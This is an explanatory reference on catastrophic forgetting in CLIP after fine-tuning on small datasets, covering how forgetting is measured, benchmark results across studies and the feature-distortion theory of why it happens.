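# Catastrophic forgetting when a pretrained vision-language model is fine-tuned on a small dataset

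## What are CLIP and fine-tuning, and what is catastrophic forgetting?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that turns images and short texts into lists of numbers, which a computer can compare to measure how well a text fits an image. It can sort photographs into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise, because a user only has to describe the categories in words. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new and usually much smaller dataset, such as a few hundred satellite photographs labelled by type of land. The model typically gets better at the new task but often gets worse at things it could do before. When that loss is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

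### How CLIP works

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each maps its input to a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors from both encoders have the same fixed length. These vectors are also called features. In most research on forgetting, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and passes them through a stack of layers called blocks. ViT-B/32 is a base-sized model with twelve blocks and patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 49 to an image. ViT-B/16 has smaller patches, 196 to an image, and ViT-L/14 is a larger network.

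Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of an image and a text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Let $f_i$ be the vector of the $i$-th image and $t_j$ the vector of the $j$-th text, both rescaled to length 1. Their inner product $\langle f_i, t_j\rangle$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

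$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau\langle f_i,t_i\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\tau\langle f_i,t_j\rangle}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau\langle f_i,t_i\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\tau\langle f_j,t_i\rangle}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$, out of all the images. $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the weights (the network's other adjustable numbers). The loss is called "contrastive" because it compares each matched pair with the mismatched pairs in the batch, and it uses no class labels.

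Classes enter afterwards. To classify an image, one writes each candidate class into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image vector:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\,\langle f, t_c\rangle$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the task. Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarity 0.27 with "a photo of a cat", 0.25 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.18 with "a photo of a truck". With $\tau = 100$ the scores are 27, 25 and 18, and the same exponential formula as in the loss turns them into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.01%. The answer is "cat", but its similarity is only 0.02 higher than that of "dog". If later training lowers the similarity with the cat sentence to 0.24 and changes nothing else, the answer becomes "dog", at 73%. Ding, Liu and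 colleagues (2022) suggest in *Don't Stop Learning* that one reason to expect CLIP to forget easily is that it never trained on the classes as such, so the margin between the right class and the next may be thin.

The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. The original ResNet-50, an older network, reached the same accuracy after training on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

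### Which weights move in fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, but researchers differ on whether this includes the text encoder. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic version, which attaches a new last layer, the head, to the image encoder. The head turns image features into class scores, and its weights start as the text vectors of the classes. The image encoder and head then train together on labelled images, without the text encoder. Other recipes train both encoders and keep the contrastive loss. This difference affects any measurement of forgetting because zero-shot classification uses both encoders, and if only one changes, image and text vectors can become misaligned.

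The most cautious alternative is a linear probe, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the head, usually by logistic regression on the features. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, a probe that starts from the text vectors and is not trained is the zero-shot classifier. A probe cannot cause forgetting, because removing the head restores the original CLIP, but it is less accurate on the new task than full fine-tuning. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, got 85.1% from a linear probe and 97.2% from full fine-tuning of the image encoder.

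Partial freezing keeps the early layers fixed and trains only the later ones, sometimes just the last block, because early layers are thought to detect general visual patterns that are useful for most tasks.

### Steps, epochs and the learning rate

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss (how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight), and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Xia's EuroSAT runs used 1,600 images in batches of 32, so each epoch took 50 steps and all six took 300. CLIP's pretraining ran for 32 epochs, or roughly 390,000 steps.

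The learning rate $\eta$ scales each move. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $g_t$ for the gradient. A weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves. Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

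$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Both start at zero, so Adam first corrects them for that and then divides the one by the square root of the other:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If every gradient is multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels, so the size of an Adam step depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on the size of the gradient. Kingma and Ba show that a step is usually no larger than about $\eta$ per weight.

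At Adam's first step, $t=1$, the corrected averages are just $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the first divided by the square root of the second is $+1$ or $-1$. If $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first by $10^{-4}$ and the second by $10^{-7}$, while Adam moves both by $10^{-4}$. The same learning rate can therefore move the whole network much further under Adam than under SGD, so a recommended learning rate of $10^{-4}$ is incomplete without the optimiser. Radford and colleagues pretrained CLIP with Adam, and much of the fine-tuning literature uses Adam or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

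### How small a small dataset is

Much of this literature studies the few-shot setting, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class. These images form the support set, which contains $KC$ images when there are $K$ images in each of $C$ classes. EuroSAT has 10 classes, so its support set contains between 10 and 160 images. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) trained for 30 epochs with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. In their one-shot diagnostic runs, the whole support set fitted into a single batch, so each run took 30 updates.

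Xia's experiments are at the upper end, with 1,600 images for EuroSAT, 1,480 for a set of cat and dog breeds, and 40 per class for a set of textures and a set of German traffic signs (somewhat under 2,000 images each). Mukhoti and colleagues used whole training sets. Their texture set has only 1,880 training images, but others have tens of thousands, so some of their evidence comes from far more data than a practitioner with a few hundred photographs has.

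### Catastrophic forgetting, then and now

Catastrophic forgetting was demonstrated three decades before CLIP. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

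Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another, and none of the modifications Ratcliff tried solved it. Both papers attributed the loss to the network storing all its knowledge in a single shared set of weights. Sharing lets a network generalise to inputs it has not seen, but it also means that learning 2+7 changes weights already used for 1+7. French describes the process as movement through the space of all possible weights. The first round of training finds a point that suits the old patterns, and the second moves to a point that suits the new ones without taking the old ones into account.

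McCloskey and Cohen tried two precautions that are still standard, varying the learning rate and freezing some of the connections, but neither reduced the interference satisfactorily. Their network was tiny and had been trained only on sums, so the result does not transfer directly to a model with CLIP's pretraining. Early evidence on whether pretraining helps was mixed. In 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported that the interference disappeared when a network had first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain, presumably because new items then resembled what it had already learned. Ratcliff had earlier tested a model with prior learning, and it still showed interference.

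CLIP has far more prior learning than any of those networks, but it still forgets. Ding and colleagues found that fine-tuning significantly damaged its ability to classify images zero-shot and to match images to captions. On the OpenCLIP discussion board, in *Will fine-tuning affect the ability of the original search?*, a user called Daydaylight asked whether training the model on 500 black cats and 500 orange cats would make it worse at finding dogs. The only reply began "In general yes" and explained that fine-tuning "typically overspecializes the model".

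Forgetting is harder to measure in CLIP than it was in the network McCloskey and Cohen studied in 1989. They could test all 17 sums their network knew, and a classifier trained on ImageNet could still be tested on ImageNet again. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs without class labels, and, as Mukhoti and colleagues note of such models generally, outsiders often have no access to the pretraining data. No one can therefore establish exactly what a fine-tuned CLIP has lost. Researchers instead compare its accuracy on a selection of other tasks before and after fine-tuning, and treat the result as a sample of the total loss. The same lack of class labels and accessible data limits the remedies. Ding and colleagues observe that the classic methods against forgetting assume one can either store examples of each old class or extract information from the original training run, but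 for CLIP it is unclear what the old classes would be, and extracting the information would take a great deal of computation.

### Models that answer in text

CLIP only scores how well a text matches an image. The vision-language models behind today's chat assistants write answers, and many of them contain a CLIP-like encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an influential early example, LLaVA, from CLIP's image encoder and an existing language model called Vicuna. A matrix $W$ converts the image features $Z$ into vectors $H = W \cdot Z$ of the kind the language model normally receives for words. They first trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes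 the same three-part arrangement at a larger scale, with a successor of CLIP called SigLIP-2 as the encoder and a small two-layer network in place of $W$. The Qwen Team also trained the connecting part first with the rest frozen, but then unfroze everything and mixed text-only data into the training to preserve the language model's abilities. Fine-tuning a model of this type on a small dataset could therefore cause forgetting in the image encoder, the connecting part or the language model.

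### The usual advice

Guides to fine-tuning CLIP without ruining it give much the same recommendations. The guide for OpenCLIP, a widely used open-source version of CLIP's code, lists four remedies for catastrophic forgetting: use a lower learning rate, freeze the early layers, average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and mix general data into the training set. It recommends a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, in practice $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ for full fine-tuning. However, its example of a "small dataset" has 100,000 samples, fifty times as many as Xia used and ten thousand times as many as a one-shot run on EuroSAT.

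Another argument for freezing layers is that a model that can change all its weights will memorise a small set of training images instead of learning the new task well. Mrabah and colleagues cite several earlier papers that make this claim, and dispute it. In their experiments on 11 datasets, full fine-tuning with plain SGD beat methods that train only a small set of parameters, while full fine-tuning with Adam collapsed. This comparison measures accuracy on the target task, not whether a low learning rate or frozen layers protect performance on other tasks.

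## How is forgetting measured in CLIP, and how much is lost?

Researchers have several ways to measure the loss on other tasks, meaning datasets not used in the fine-tuning. For one model and one dataset, the loss is 2 percentage points by one measure and 28 by another.

### The measures

The most direct measure is zero-shot accuracy on another dataset, before and after. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $\theta$ the fine-tuned weights, and $\mathcal{A}_{ZS}(\theta, D)$ the zero-shot accuracy on dataset $D$. The change in percentage points is

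$$\Delta_{ZS} = \mathcal{A}_{ZS}(\theta, D) - \mathcal{A}_{ZS}(\theta_0, D)$$

Retention turns the same comparison into a percentage of the starting accuracy:

$$\text{retention} = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathcal{A}_{ZS}(\theta, D)}{\mathcal{A}_{ZS}(\theta_0, D)}$$

In Xia's tests, the pretrained ViT-B/32 got 61.33% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred everyday categories. If fine-tuning lowered that score by 20 points, retention would be 67%. Retention never reaches zero, because random guessing on a hundred classes still gets 1% right.

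ΔLP, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed, uses a linear probe instead of the text descriptions. One trains a probe for dataset $D$ on the features of the pretrained image encoder, trains another on the features of the fine-tuned encoder, and subtracts:

$$\Delta_{LP} = \mathcal{A}_{LP}(\theta, D) - \mathcal{A}_{LP}(\theta_0, D)$$

A negative value means the other task has become harder to learn from the encoder's features, and a positive value means fine-tuning helped.

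Few-shot studies often split the classes of one dataset in two, fine-tune on one half and measure zero-shot accuracy on the other. This is a narrower test, since both halves contain the same kind of image. A model could do well on types of flower it never trained on and still have become much worse at recognising cars.

### Why the measures disagree

Zero-shot classification depends on two things: whether the image vectors of different classes lie apart from one another, and whether they lie near the right text vectors. A linear probe needs only the first. Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except rotate every image vector by the same rotation $R$. A probe with weights $w_c$ for class $c$ used to give the score $\langle w_c, f\rangle$. A new probe with weights $Rw_c$ gives

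$$\langle Rw_c, Rf\rangle = \langle w_c, f\rangle$$

so every prediction stays the same and ΔLP is zero. The zero-shot scores become $\langle t_c, Rf\rangle$, because the text vectors have not rotated, and the highest of these may belong to any class.

Real fine-tuning does more than rotate, but it gives a similar result. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Mukhoti and colleagues tested CLIP on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes in 45 classes. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 28.44 points, while ΔLP was only −2.16. Over all eight other datasets in that test, the zero-shot loss averages 14.9 points and the probe loss 5.7.

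The head also affects how well the image vectors align with the text vectors. In two of their runs on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the head started as the text vectors in the first and as an already trained probe in the second. Probes on the two resulting encoders both classified 98.5% of the signs correctly, but zero-shot accuracy rose by 66.1 points in the first run and only 18.4 in the second, where the image vectors had adapted to a head that no longer matched the text vectors.

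The loss measured by linear probe (ΔLP) is sometimes larger than the loss in zero-shot accuracy. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, CLIP's accuracy on traffic signs fell 8.39 points by linear probe and 6.39 points zero-shot. Its zero-shot accuracy on the signs was at most 34% before fine-tuning, so it had less room to fall.

Mukhoti and colleagues prefer ΔLP because they consider an encoder to have kept its knowledge of the classes if its features still separate them. That is reasonable for measuring what the encoder still contains. But a probe needs labelled images for every other task, and people who choose CLIP so that they can search or classify with typed descriptions usually have none, so the loss in zero-shot accuracy is the relevant measure for them.

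### A benchmark on ten datasets

Mukhoti and colleagues ran the first broad benchmark, in which they fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten image datasets with six methods. Two of the methods add L2-SP, a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The other four are:

- ordinary fine-tuning of the image encoder, with a head that starts as the text vectors;
- the same, but with a head that starts as a trained linear probe;
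- FLYP ("Fine-tune Like You Pretrain"), which trains both encoders on the target task with CLIP's original contrastive loss;
- a variant of FLYP that trains both encoders with an ordinary classification loss.

All runs used AdamW, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 128. The table gives the average ΔLP over the other datasets for the first three of these methods. The step counts were calculated from the batch size and the number of epochs.

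| Target task | Classes | Training images | Steps (approx.) | ΔLP, ordinary | ΔLP, probe first | ΔLP, FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 1,880 | 1,100 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −4.92 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 8,144 | 2,200 | −1.56 | −0.63 | −0.01 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 45 | 18,900 | 2,200 | −3.79 | −2.27 | −5.42 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 19,600 | 1,800 | −5.72 | −3.75 | −6.70 |
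| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 26,640 | 2,300 | −5.90 | −0.94 | −8.50 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 50,000 | 3,900 | −1.60 | −0.81 | −3.35 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 50,000 | 3,900 | −0.96 | −0.11 | −1.16 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 60,000 | 4,700 | −8.76 | −6.02 | −8.64 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 73,257 | 5,700 | −11.12 | −8.73 | −10.74 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 100,000 | −1.26 | −0.87 | −1.60 |

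Every entry is negative. Starting from a trained probe reduced the loss on all ten targets. FLYP lost more than ordinary fine-tuning on seven of them, which is perhaps surprising because it imitates pretraining and trains both encoders together. Its zero-shot losses can also be larger. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, they average 20.9 points, compared with 14.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on DTD, the smallest dataset (1,880 training images), caused a loss of 3.01 points, while fine-tuning on SVHN (73,257 images) caused a loss of 11.12. The SVHN run took about five times as many steps, which may explain part of the difference. Per thousand steps, the loss was slightly larger for DTD (2.7 points against 1.9), although there is no reason to think that it grows evenly with the number of steps. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet run was by far the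 longest and caused a loss of only 1.26 points.

The content of the images seems to matter more. CIFAR-100 and MNIST are similar in size and took a similar number of steps, but MNIST, which contains only grey handwritten digits, caused a drop nine times as large. The number of classes is a poor guide to narrowness, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, like MNIST, but caused a drop of only 1.60. Because the datasets differ in many ways, these comparisons suggest that narrow data increases forgetting but don't show how much of the forgetting comes from narrowness alone.

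Fine-tuning on SVHN caused the largest loss but also the largest improvement on the new task. A linear probe on the original CLIP got 65.47% on SVHN, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 97.3%. On DTD, accuracy rose from 72.08% to 77.18%.

The averages include gains as well as losses. Fine-tuning on GTSRB (traffic signs) raised probe accuracy on SVHN (house numbers) by 16.81 points, presumably because both involve reading digits. Without that gain, the average change for GTSRB would be −9.1 instead of −5.9. Fine-tuning on SVHN raised zero-shot accuracy on MNIST by 38 points but lowered probe accuracy by 18.38 points on cars and 24.14 points on CIFAR-100.

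ImageNet is an even clearer case. The figure of −1.26 is an average over seven other datasets, which exclude CIFAR because its classes overlap with ImageNet's. When Mukhoti and colleagues compared different models, they also left out cars and MNIST, and the average for the same run over the remaining five datasets was −3.02. A single forgetting score therefore depends heavily on which other tasks the researchers include.

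In that comparison, larger models forgot less. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the loss was 4.01 points for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, 3.02 for ViT-B/32, 2.92 for ViT-B/16 and 2.33 for ViT-L/14. The large versions of DINOv2 and MAE, two vision models trained on images without text, also forgot less than the base versions. Mukhoti and colleagues made this comparison only on ImageNet, so it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on a few hundred photographs of one narrow subject.

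Using a large model and varied data doesn't eliminate forgetting. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 on ShareGPT4V, a general collection of images with long captions, lowered average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%. Accuracy fell most on fine-grained tasks, and was 25.83% on identifying aircraft models after fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning in several rounds

Ding and colleagues had already made a systematic study of forgetting in CLIP in 2022, with a single target task and a different way of testing. They cut out 596,974 objects in 80 categories from COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, and fine-tuned ViT-B/32 to classify them. They used Adam, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 15 epochs, or about 90,000 steps. Then they measured zero-shot accuracy on 351 ImageNet classes. They also compared training both encoders with training only one:

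| | Accuracy on COCO objects | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet classes | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.36% | 62.62% | 100% |
| Both encoders | 74.21% | 44.17% | 71% |
| Image encoder only | 74.11% | 38.84% | 62% |
| Text encoder only | 64.86% | 56.44% | 90% |

Training only the image encoder caused the most forgetting and did no better on the target task than training both encoders. Training only the text encoder caused much less forgetting but lost more than nine points on the target task. Ding and colleagues suggest that it causes less forgetting because the gradient reaches only the words in the class names and the template, though the shared weights still change.

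They also split the 80 categories into eight groups of ten and trained on one group after another. When both encoders were trained, zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet classes ended at 50.01%, a smaller loss than in the single long run. Forgetting now appeared within the target task, where accuracy on the earlier groups ended an average of 18.45 points below its level just after the model had trained on them.

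Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, used a harder sequence in which the subject changed from one dataset to the next. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on eleven datasets in turn, for 1,000 steps each, from aircraft through textures, flowers and food to cars and indoor and outdoor scenes. After each stage they tested the model on all eleven. To measure how well zero-shot ability survives during the sequence, their "Transfer" score averages each dataset's accuracies from before the model trained on it, then averages the results across datasets.

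With the datasets in alphabetical order, Transfer fell from 69.4% for the original CLIP to 44.6%. In a second, random order, it fell from 65.4% to 46.6%. (The starting values differ because the dataset that comes first has no score.) Cars did worst in the alphabetical order, with accuracy averaging 20.5% over the nine stages before the model trained on that dataset, compared with 64.7% at the start.

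Caltech-101, a set of photographs of common objects, came second, so its Transfer score is the accuracy after a single round of 1,000 training steps on aircraft. Accuracy on Caltech-101 had fallen from 88.4% to 67.1%.

Zheng and colleagues also divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into groups and fine-tuned CLIP on one group after another. With ten classes at a time, the final model's accuracy on all hundred classes was 53.23%. With two at a time, it was 18.89%. The original CLIP, without training on CIFAR-100, got almost 66%, so both models were less accurate on the dataset after training on all of its classes than before.

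### Losses in search

Many people also use CLIP to match images to captions, which is a separate ability from classification. The usual measure is recall at 1 (R@1), the percentage of searches in which the top result is correct. Ding and colleagues found larger losses here than in classification. After they fine-tuned both encoders on COCO objects, R@1 on COCO fell from 69.34% to 32.54% for finding an image's caption, and from 49.67% to 25.49% for finding a caption's image. They had expected a good method to improve these scores, since the captions mention the objects the model had trained on.

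In *ProbVLM*, Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on four sets of captioned images and tested each model on all four. Two sets are narrow, covering birds and flowers, while COCO and Flickr30k show everyday scenes. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on flowers raised image-to-caption R@1 on flowers from 54.5% to 80.7%, but lowered it from 79.0% to 51.4% on Flickr30k and from 50.6% to 24.8% on COCO. Fine-tuning on COCO raised R@1 on Flickr30k from 79.0% to 86.7% and lowered it by only 3.8 points on birds and 6.6 on flowers. They attribute the difference to niche datasets covering only a small part of the space of possible images.

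The figures for the model they fine-tuned on birds are less certain. The paper's appendix gives its R@1 on COCO as 32.6%, and the main text gives 8.8%. Both are well below the starting 50.6%, but the drop is 18.0 points by the first figure and 41.8 by the second.

### Why the 2026 figures look so much worse

Mukhoti and colleagues found that CLIP lost three to six points after fine-tuning on textures, satellite images or traffic signs. For the same three targets, Xia found in November 2026 that CLIP retained 21.4%, 41.2% and 7.0% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. Most of the gap comes from what the two studies measured, as the table shows by converting Mukhoti and colleagues' results step by step. The second-to-last column assumes that their CLIP also started at 61.33% on CIFAR-100.

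| Target task | Average ΔLP | ΔLP on CIFAR-100 | Zero-shot change on CIFAR-100 | The same as retention | Retention in Xia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | −3.01 | −8.23 | −20.99 | about 66% | 21.4% |
| EuroSAT | −5.72 | −9.78 | −24.64 | about 60% | 41.2% |
| GTSRB | −5.90 | −19.81 | −42.57 | about 31% | 7.0% |

CIFAR-100 is one of the tasks that suffer most, so measuring forgetting on it alone overstates the average loss. In Xia's EuroSAT runs, retention was also much higher on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, than on CIFAR-100 (83.6% versus 41.2%). Using zero-shot accuracy instead of the probe at least doubles the measured loss again.

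A real difference remains in the last two columns, and it must come from how the two studies trained their models. DTD allows the fairest comparison, because both studies used ViT-B/32, 1,880 training images, AdamW and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Xia's runs were shorter, at about 350 steps against 1,100, so longer training can't explain their greater loss of accuracy. They also used smaller batches (32 images against 128) and reached the full learning rate after about 18 steps instead of 500. The head's starting weights may also have contributed. When Mukhoti and colleagues started from a trained probe instead of the text vectors, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 after DTD fell by 8.12 points instead of 20.99. Neither study varied the batch size or the speed at which the learning rate rose on its own, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to Xia's models keeping only about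 a fifth of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 while Mukhoti's kept about two thirds.

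## Why does training on a few examples change answers about everything else?

After training on satellite images, CLIP gets worse at recognising everyday objects, although the training data contain none. All of a network's answers depend on the same weights, but that doesn't explain which answers change most or why they get worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed explanation, called feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of other inputs closer to where they were, so one head can no longer fit both.

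### A network with two layers

Kumar and colleagues analysed a network that is simple enough for exact results. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into $k$ features, and a head $v$ turns the features into a single number:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

$B$ corresponds to CLIP's image encoder. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs and let $Y$ hold the right answers. The loss is the squared error $\lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient with respect to the features is

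$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

(The paper has the opposite sign here, which doesn't affect the argument.) Because $X$ is the last factor, every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$, so $(\nabla_B L)\,u = 0$, and training never changes the features $Bu$. The features change only in the directions that the training inputs span, meaning sums of multiples of those inputs.

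With 10 training inputs of 10,000 numbers each, the features therefore stay fixed in at least 9,990 directions. But the head applies to every input, so as it adapts to the features that have changed, it also changes the answers for inputs whose features stayed the same.

### A worked example

This illustration uses numbers made up for this reference. A model with a two-part input and one feature outputs $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, with $v = b_1 = b_2 = 1$ at the start. The only training example is the input $(1,0)$ with a target of 4.

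The loss is $(vb_1-4)^2$. It doesn't contain $b_2$, which therefore stays at 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the other two weights follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1-4)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1-4)\,v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant. It starts at zero, so $v$ and $b_1$ stay equal, and training ends at $v = b_1 = 2$. The answer for $(0,1)$, which was not a training input, has changed from 1 to 2. The table compares this with training only one of the layers.

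| What trains | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Answer for (1,0) | Answer for (0,1) | Answer for (0.6,0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Head and features | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Head only | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Features only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |

All three kinds of training fit the example perfectly, but which one does best on other inputs depends on the true rule. If the rule is $4(x_1+x_2)$, the pretrained features were already right and only the head needed to change. Training the head alone then gives the right answer everywhere, while full fine-tuning gives 2 for $(0,1)$ instead of 4. Kumar and colleagues analysed this case.

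If $(0,1)$ belongs to another task, its answer should have stayed at 1. Training only the head does the most damage, but restoring the old head ($v=1$) repairs it completely. After full fine-tuning, restoring the old head gives 1 for $(0,1)$, but 2.0 for $(0.6,0.8)$ instead of 1.4, because that input overlaps with the training example. CLIP is closer to full fine-tuning with the old head restored, since each task has its own head, made from its own class descriptions. Freezing the head doesn't protect the overlapping input either. Its answer moves from 1.4 to 3.2.

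The relative size of the layers also matters. With $v = 10$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 0.1$, the network starts with the same answers as before, but after the same training its answer for $(0,1)$ is 1.0007. With $v = 0.1$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 10$, that answer is 3.997. In both cases, nearly all the change is in the layer with the smaller weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analysed a related kind of linear network and found four regimes, which differ in how well the network can reuse its pretrained features and learn new ones. The relative scale of the starting weights in different layers was an important factor there too.

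### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning must leave some error on shifted inputs, under these assumptions:

- One rule, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, gives the right answer for all inputs, both those like the training data and those unlike it.
- The pretrained features $B_0$ are good, which means within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$ once one allows for rotation.
- The training inputs span a space $S$ of fewer than $d-k$ dimensions.
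- The shifted inputs vary in every direction, including those outside $S$.
- The head starts at random or at zero, and training follows gradient flow.

Then at every moment $t$ of fine-tuning, the mean squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ on the shifted inputs satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

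Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the true rule written as one vector. The cosine measures the overlap between the directions the pretrained features respond to ($R_0$) and the directions outside the training data ($S^\perp$). It must be above zero, which is almost always true if the data contain any randomness. $\varphi$ is the error of the starting head $v_0$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. The bound grows as the starting head gets worse. If $\epsilon$ is large, the bracket is negative and the bound is trivial, so the theorem applies only to good features.

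The proof uses the same balance between layers as the example, but in a general form: $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant during training. Features outside $S$ don't change, so the network can be right there only if the head gets close to $v_\star$. A random head starts far from $v_\star$, so it has to move a long way. The balance then forces the features inside $S$ to move a long way too, which makes the answers there wrong. The network therefore always gets some inputs wrong, however early training stops and however small the steps are.

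Training only the head, known as linear probing, leads to zero error on the shifted inputs if the pretrained features are perfect. When the features are slightly imperfect, fine-tuning has lower error than linear probing on inputs like the training data, because it can correct the features instead of leaving them fixed.

### The test on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues then trained real networks on images from one source and tested them on images of the same classes from another, using six training sets and ten shifted test sets. For example, they trained on sketches from DomainNet and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. For a set of satellite images, they trained on North America and tested on Africa and Europe. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining, including CLIP's, for the other training sets.

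The table gives accuracy in per cent. "In distribution" means new images from the same source as the training data. LP-FT ("linear probe, then fine-tune") trains the head alone before training the whole model.

| | In distribution, average of 6 | Shifted, average of 10 | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
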